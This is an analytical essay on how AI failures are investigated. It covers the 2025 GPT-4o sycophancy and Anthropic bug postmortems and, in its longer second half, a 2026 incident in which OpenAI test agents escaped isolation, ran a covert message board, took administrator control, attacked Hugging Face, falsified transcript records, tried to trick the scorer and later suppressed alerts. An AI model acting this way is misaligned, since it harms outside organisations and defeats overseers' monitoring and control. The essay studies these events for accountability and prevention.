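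When a failure is rare, even an accurate coder can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose ten of 1,000 transcripts contain an unauthorised purchase. A language model finds nine of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the other 990, or about 20. More than two thirds of the 29 transcripts it flags are false alarms. A person can check 29 transcripts in an afternoon, but a researcher who published the count unchecked would report almost three times the true number of transcripts with unauthorised purchases.

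People should therefore read the flagged transcripts and a random sample of the unflagged ones, where the missed cases will be. They should also develop the first set of categories themselves. A language model applying a fixed list will find what is on the list, as the coders of the pilots' reports did, and it may do so very consistently. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025), an analysis of 900 agent transcripts, discloses that AI created all of its tables from the raw data and wrote the first draft of its conclusion. People reviewed both, but readers have to take more on trust than if two people had independently coded the same transcripts.

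### Two company postmortems

Outsiders can seldom read the transcripts from a major AI failure or talk to the staff involved, so they depend on what companies publish. Two postmortems from 2025 contain more information than most.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, excessively flattering. The model praised poor ideas and encouraged users' anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published two accounts of the failure. The update had combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes "had looked beneficial individually" but may have caused the problem together.

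The more valuable part of OpenAI's account concerns the decision to launch. The model had done well in automated tests, and users in a small trial liked it. But some of the expert testers, who talk to a model before release, had said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the good results. It launched the model, and later acknowledged that this was the wrong decision. It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative.

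The new rule is a better remedy than just adding a test for sycophancy, because the next problem will probably be something else. But the account leaves out who made the decision, how the testers' doubts reached them and whether there was pressure to release on time. An interviewer using the critical decision method would have asked about all of this. Without the answers, it is hard to judge whether people would follow the new rule when the next deadline approaches.

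Anthropic's postmortem, published in September 2025, is stronger on the technical causes. Three separate bugs had made Claude's answers worse in August and early September:

- The system sent some requests to servers set up for much longer documents. This affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, but a routine change on 29 August to how traffic was distributed raised the share to 16% in the worst hour.
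- A wrong setting on some servers occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.
- A change to how the system selected each word exposed a hidden fault in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips.

The third bug is also a case of withdrawing a lesson too early. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers noticed that the system sometimes dropped the most likely next word, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. They reviewed an old remedy and had a reason to drop it, as a good owner of a lesson would, but they were mistaken about the cause. The postmortem does not explain how they tested the system without the workaround before removing it.

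Users had been complaining for weeks. Anthropic says it relied too much on evaluations that missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It also had no clear way to connect the complaints with its recent changes, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Most of its remedies are technical, such as more sensitive evaluations that also run on the live service.

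In both cases people noticed that something was wrong before the measurements showed it, but hindsight may make such reports look more reliable than they are. Neither company disclosed how often testers have doubts about a model that turns out to be fine, or how many complaints arrive in an ordinary week. A reasonable rule would be that such reports are enough to start an inquiry, in which someone reads the conversations and talks to the people who complained, but not always enough to stop a launch.

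### Who made the decision?

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make a wider argument about the gaps in these postmortems in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They argue that AI developers treat safety as a property of the model that a benchmark can measure, when it depends on the whole system of people, incentives and technology around the model. The title refers to *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety, and to AUC, a common score for how well a model separates two categories.

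Kroll and colleagues list six lessons that AI organisations have not learned from disasters such as Challenger and Chernobyl. Organisations underestimate risks, reward growth over caution, work in a permanent rush and discourage bad news. They also assume that safe components make a safe system, and push responsibility onto operators and users. OpenAI's individually beneficial changes are a fairly good example of the mistake about components. To describe the shift of responsibility, Kroll and colleagues use Elish's term "moral crumple zone", meaning a person who absorbs the blame for a failure they could barely control. They apply it to the safety driver who was charged with negligent homicide after an automated Uber car killed a woman in 2018.

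Their most practical proposal is traceability, the ability to follow a system's behaviour back to the decisions behind it. Software tools automatically save every version of the code, but developers usually record their reasons for changing a goal haphazardly or not at all. At the invented shop, the version history would show when the engineer told the agent to prefer newer documents, but not that he did it because of an old help article. Kroll and colleagues warn that paperwork alone achieves little, and that a large volume of irrelevant records can be worse than none. The people who make decisions have to use the records while they work.

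Kroll and colleagues offer site reliability engineering as proof that software companies can do this. Its central tool is the error budget, the amount of downtime a service may have before its team must stop releasing new features. Managers agree to the limit in advance, so an engineer who wants to delay a release does not have to argue the case from scratch each time. A company could set a similar budget for an agent's wrong refunds. But flattery is harder to notice and count than a website outage, and some users enjoy it. Kroll and colleagues accept that error budgets work partly because reliability is good for business, and that regulators may have to step in where safety is not.

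Their evidence is open to Perrow's complaint about accident investigations, because they chose well-known disasters. Kroll and colleagues also reject the idea that AI is too novel for traditional safety methods. They are persuasive about launches, deadlines and responsibility, which an investigator can study in an AI company as in any other, but less so about why a model behaves as it does. OpenAI could have learned from a perfect record of decisions who approved each change to GPT-4o, but not how the changes combined in training. To find that out for just three changes, OpenAI would have to train and compare up to eight versions of the model, one for each combination.

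## What did the inquiries into the July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident show?

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's AI agents escaped the isolated environment where the company was testing how well they could attack software. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part, mostly between 11 and 13 July. They obtained internal credentials and code, and Hugging Face reported that they had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

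OpenAI and an outside team each published a report on 26 August. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) compares the two. OpenAI's 37 pages cover the technical history and the planned remedies, while the outside team's 91 pages focus on what the agents did over about a week in July. The reports contain a great deal about the agents but very little about why people let the tests continue.

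### What staff knew before the attack

The earliest events looked harmless. On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach. It left a note in an internal software store that many agents shared: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents came across such notes and added their own, and the store became an improvised message board. OpenAI gives enough dates in its technical report to separate what staff had seen from what they learned later:

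| Date | What staff had seen | What emerged later | What an interviewer would ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using the board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | Agents had been leaving each other notes for two weeks | What did the team conclude, and whom did it tell? |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using the store as a message board | Agents had gained administrator access to the store the day before | Why did on-call staff advise that the run need not stop? |
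| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the store | The agents had kept that control for more than a week | Did anyone connect this with the June alert? |
| 7 July | Staff had rebuilt the store and blocked the weaknesses they knew about, and the tests resumed | The store had other weaknesses that nobody knew about | Who approved the restart, and on what evidence? |
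| 19 July | An alert showed unusual account activity inside OpenAI | Agents had already attacked Hugging Face | Why had nobody noticed during the attack? |

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, treat these events as a 64-day series of failures that ended on 29 July, when OpenAI shut down the last active version of the main model. They describe the May signs as "ignored" and the June alert as "overridden", which goes further than OpenAI's account. OpenAI reported that a team observed the activity in May and that on-call staff gave advice in June, but not how the team interpreted the activity or what the staff were thinking.

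Nguyen and colleagues also link the wrong figure to the 27 June alert, about 1,200 agents exchanging over 70,000 messages and files. The outside team counted those between 8 and 13 July. Anyone who thinks 1,200 agents were on the board in June will find the on-call advice reckless, so the wrong date adds to the hindsight bias of readers who already know about the attack.

Some criticism does not depend on hindsight. Forbidden internet access was a failure of isolation on the day it occurred, whereas a note asking for a missing file looks ominous only to someone who knows what happened in July. The June alert is harder to judge. The agents were supposed to be attacking software, so a security alert during the test may have looked routine. Letting the run continue seems careless if staff saw one such alert a month, but it looks more like ordinary triage if they saw 20 a day. OpenAI's account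 does not establish how common these alerts were. However, responders had also found that agents in separate tests were communicating, which they could have recognized as a problem without knowing about a later attack.

In its account of 5 and 6 July, OpenAI wrote that the board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Its responders had identified the board eight days earlier. What they knew apparently did not reach those leaders, much as the warning about reactor cooling stalled at Babcock & Wilcox.

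Before the restart, staff removed the shared credentials, blocked the known weaknesses and reported one to the software's maker. These were single-loop corrections, in Argyris's terms, because staff then resumed the same kind of test. Agents reached the internet again within about a day.

OpenAI later found another reason why the repairs had not been enough. The model behind most of the attack had been in training while the board and the internet access were available. OpenAI searched the records of one training run and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply. Rebuilding the store could not undo behaviour that training had reinforced. Staff could hardly have known this on 7 July, because OpenAI did the analysis after the attack, but they did know that agents had controlled the store for days, which was a good reason to wait.

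Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. That inquiry looks absurd only because we now know who the attacker was. It is fairer to ask why OpenAI's monitoring had not alerted the researchers running the tests, a point Forlini raises.

### Remedies and hindsight

OpenAI conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. This wording is fair to the on-call staff, but it does not specify which signals they should have acted on, or how.

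Hindsight also affects the evidence for one of the remedies. OpenAI now uses AI to monitor agents' written reasoning much more widely, and says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI revised the system after the incident, so its designers already knew the case. A better test would measure how the system performs on incidents its designers have not seen and how many false alarms it raises.

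OpenAI's new rule on pausing is more promising. It expects teams that receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. On 27 June responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so the rule would probably have required a pause if the alert counted as severe. The rule makes stopping the default, and anyone who wants to continue has to justify it. OpenAI also plans to specify who can pause a test and who must approve its restart, which suggests that this was unclear before.

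### How the outside team worked

The outside team consisted of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of the non-profit METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no fee, although OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes their methods and mistakes in unusual detail.

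On 29 July the team agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions the agents had received, how their reasoning developed and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed. The team expected to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because the first data had gaps and OpenAI invited it back twice.

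The first set of about 285 transcripts shows the risk of selecting cases by outcome. OpenAI had assembled it by searching for signs of the intrusion, so it revealed little about agents that had seen the board but stayed out of the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board, some of which were already in the first set. Selecting transcripts this way makes it possible to estimate how many agents joined in. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack, more than 90% took part in it.

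Wijk and colleagues checked whether they had most of the evidence by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. If a tenth of the messages had come from agents outside their collection, about ten would have had no matching transcript. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although parts of many transcripts were missing.

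They also sampled 30 agents and found that nine had carried out tasks that originated with a single coordinating agent. This is enough to show that one agent had wide influence, but because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%.

### An AI model analyses its own kind

The team of three could not read all 1,300 transcripts, many of which ran to millions of words or word fragments. So they used agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to sort messages into categories and pick out passages for a person to check. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the team had to accept much of it without checking.

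Wijk and colleagues report that they took some time to catch errors in the analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which may have made the agents seem better coordinated or less deceptive than they were. It was also bad at distinguishing attempts to trick the test's automated scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so the team merged the two categories.

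GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack and accounted for about 5% of the agents. The team found no sign that it had lied in its analysis but could not rule this out. Having another developer's model repeat part of the work would have been a useful check, although OpenAI might have objected to sharing its transcripts with a competitor.

The transcripts were not entirely reliable, because in at least 96 of them, or about 7%, agents had falsified the record of some of their actions. For example, one command should have returned "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". All the cases the team found were small, obvious experiments. More careful falsification would be harder to find, so 7% is a minimum.

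OpenAI's report is more reassuring, stating that none of the attempts OpenAI observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a different record from the transcripts that the team received. An investigator would need to establish whether they do before relying on either record.

The team also could not rerun the main model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. The restriction was a sensible precaution, but being able to rerun the system is one of the few advantages that investigators of AI systems have over investigators of plane crashes.

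### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

The two reports explain the attack differently. OpenAI describes agents trying to cheat by finding the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had worked out how to produce the required answers within hours of setting up the board. The remaining obstacle was the automated scorer. In their reasoning, the agents wrongly described it as checking how they had obtained the answers. On this account, the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

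The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Moving the solutions somewhere safer might have prevented the attack OpenAI describes, but would have done little to stop agents that already had their answers. The second explanation is better supported, because Wijk and colleagues traced it through the agents' messages and actions as well as their written reasoning, which can be misleading on its own. That explanation still depends partly on the analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol.

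The reports agree that impossible tasks played a large part. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. This comparison is stronger evidence than most accident reports contain, because it includes the tasks that caused little trouble.

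OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that kept trying for a long time, and messages from other agents. All three concern the models or the test. Nguyen and colleagues start with the people who set the goals, loosened some of the controls and restarted the run. Both explanations can be true, but investigators who examine only the agents will miss any causes that lie in those people's decisions.

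### Comparison with an accident inquiry

The outside inquiry at OpenAI shared the aim of an air accident investigation, which is prevention and not blame, but worked under very different conditions:

| | METR and Redwood | Air accident inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Agreed with OpenAI | Set by the investigating authority |
| Access | Records that OpenAI supplied, and conversations with nine researchers | A legal right to examine the wreckage and relevant records |
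| Decisions by staff and managers | Out of scope | Normally in scope |
| Final text | OpenAI could remove any non-public information | The authority decides, after considering comments |
| Time | Four weeks from agreement to publication | Often a year or more |

The speed was useful because other AI developers run similar tests and could learn from the report within weeks. OpenAI also gave generous access. It handed over more than a thousand transcripts that it described as unredacted, including the agents' full written reasoning, and its staff answered questions during a crisis. Wijk and colleagues call the exercise "an excellent precedent". They have an interest in being invited back, but they also explain in detail what they could not check.

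OpenAI used its right to redact parts of the report. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. One exception they mark concerns how the company had trained and used the main model. OpenAI also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and the team made some changes in response.

Critics object that the company set the terms of the inquiry. Nguyen and colleagues warn that an inquiry that starts from the model's behaviour risks "building the company's defense for it". SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* reports a wider complaint that AI companies have too much control over investigations of their own incidents.

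Both verdicts are reasonable, because the inquiry set a good precedent for giving outsiders evidence but a poor one for deciding what they may investigate. An airline cannot exclude its own maintenance decisions from a crash inquiry, but OpenAI and the team agreed to exclude OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation and its planned remedies. The decision to let the run continue after the 27 June alert was therefore outside the team's questions, even though the alert fell within the dates it covered.

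### What is missing about staff decisions

In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. The outside team talked to researchers, but about the agents and the data. So neither report explains what the on-call staff thought they were seeing on 27 June, whether anyone argued for stopping, or whether a deadline influenced the restart on 7 July. OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing how it had responded to the early signs.

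Those answers may have become harder to get. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of them had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the incident, and that one of the two was METR's technical contact. The contact said OpenAI told him he was dismissed because of how he communicated with METR. In an open letter, the three warned that the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak.

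OpenAI denies this. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the three researchers had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. They also said OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. Nguyen and colleagues describe the three as researchers who "raised alarms", which is accurate but leaves out OpenAI's explanation.

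Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but what the remaining staff believe may matter more to an investigator. An engineer who was on call in June now has to consider the dismissals and the lawyers before speaking frankly. Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. These officials are looking into who was responsible, but no independent safety investigator has examined the same decisions.

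### What happened after the fixes

OpenAI's isolation controls failed again within weeks of its report. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past restrictions on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and then paused other training and tool use for its most capable models. This response was far more cautious than the one in June, so the company had apparently become more willing to stop.

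A later disclosure raises doubts about the monitoring. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The Associated Press does not give the date of the failure, which may have preceded the August changes. Either way, it is a serious problem for a plan that depends so heavily on monitoring.

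Other incidents came to light late. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports an allegation that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June. The alleged access came before the attack on Hugging Face, so it is not evidence that the fixes failed. SC Media reports that OpenAI has since confirmed that its agents accessed a statistics portal used by Australia's social services agency. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI has been reviewing its agents' past activity and notifying the organisations affected. An organisation that hears about an intrusion months afterwards may already have deleted the logs it needs to investigate.

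The allegation about Australia comes from a lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed on 16 November. According to Xinhua, Bonta also alleges that OpenAI told his investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. IBTimes UK points out that these are incidents OpenAI reported itself, not confirmed attacks. No court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI replied that every major AI developer faces the same problem and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

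The larger number does not prove that control was getting worse, because OpenAI was searching old records for such incidents. The gap between 80 and 27 is more informative. Some of it may come from different definitions, but Bonta's office had issued a subpoena on 30 September, which may have produced information that OpenAI did not disclose voluntarily. The drawback is that OpenAI's admissions are now part of a case against it, which gives its lawyers a reason to write less down next time.

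### Proposals for a standing investigator

Members of Congress have introduced at least two bills for a public body that would investigate incidents like this one. Senator Ed Markey's bill would create an independent five-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*, the board could issue subpoenas and would have to publish its findings. It would also run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses. Markey wants the board to examine organisational factors as well as technical ones, which would include decisions like the restart on 7 July.

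The second proposal is the ROOT CAUSE Act, which Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced in the House of Representatives on 18 November. DiMolfetta (2026) reported it in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, alongside a proposal for safeguards on the government's own AI agents. The board would belong to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and a majority of its members would have to vote for an investigation. It would have no power to enforce rules or assign liability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. The bill has rules on conflicts of interest and access to information, but the article does not mention subpoena power.

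Either board could begin work without an invitation from the company, unlike the METR and Redwood team. Markey's is better designed for a case like OpenAI's, because the missing evidence is about the company's own decisions, which it has little reason to volunteer. Markey's board would also be more independent, because CISA belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, which dismissed the Cyber Safety Review Board's members in 2025.

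But Markey's board might not have taken this case. It would investigate major incidents on federal civilian systems and on other systems, particularly those that support critical infrastructure, and a website for sharing AI models may not qualify. The system for near misses could have been more useful, because it could collect reports before anyone outside the company is harmed. An OpenAI employee could have reported the 27 June alert to it, but only if they already thought the alert was worth reporting.
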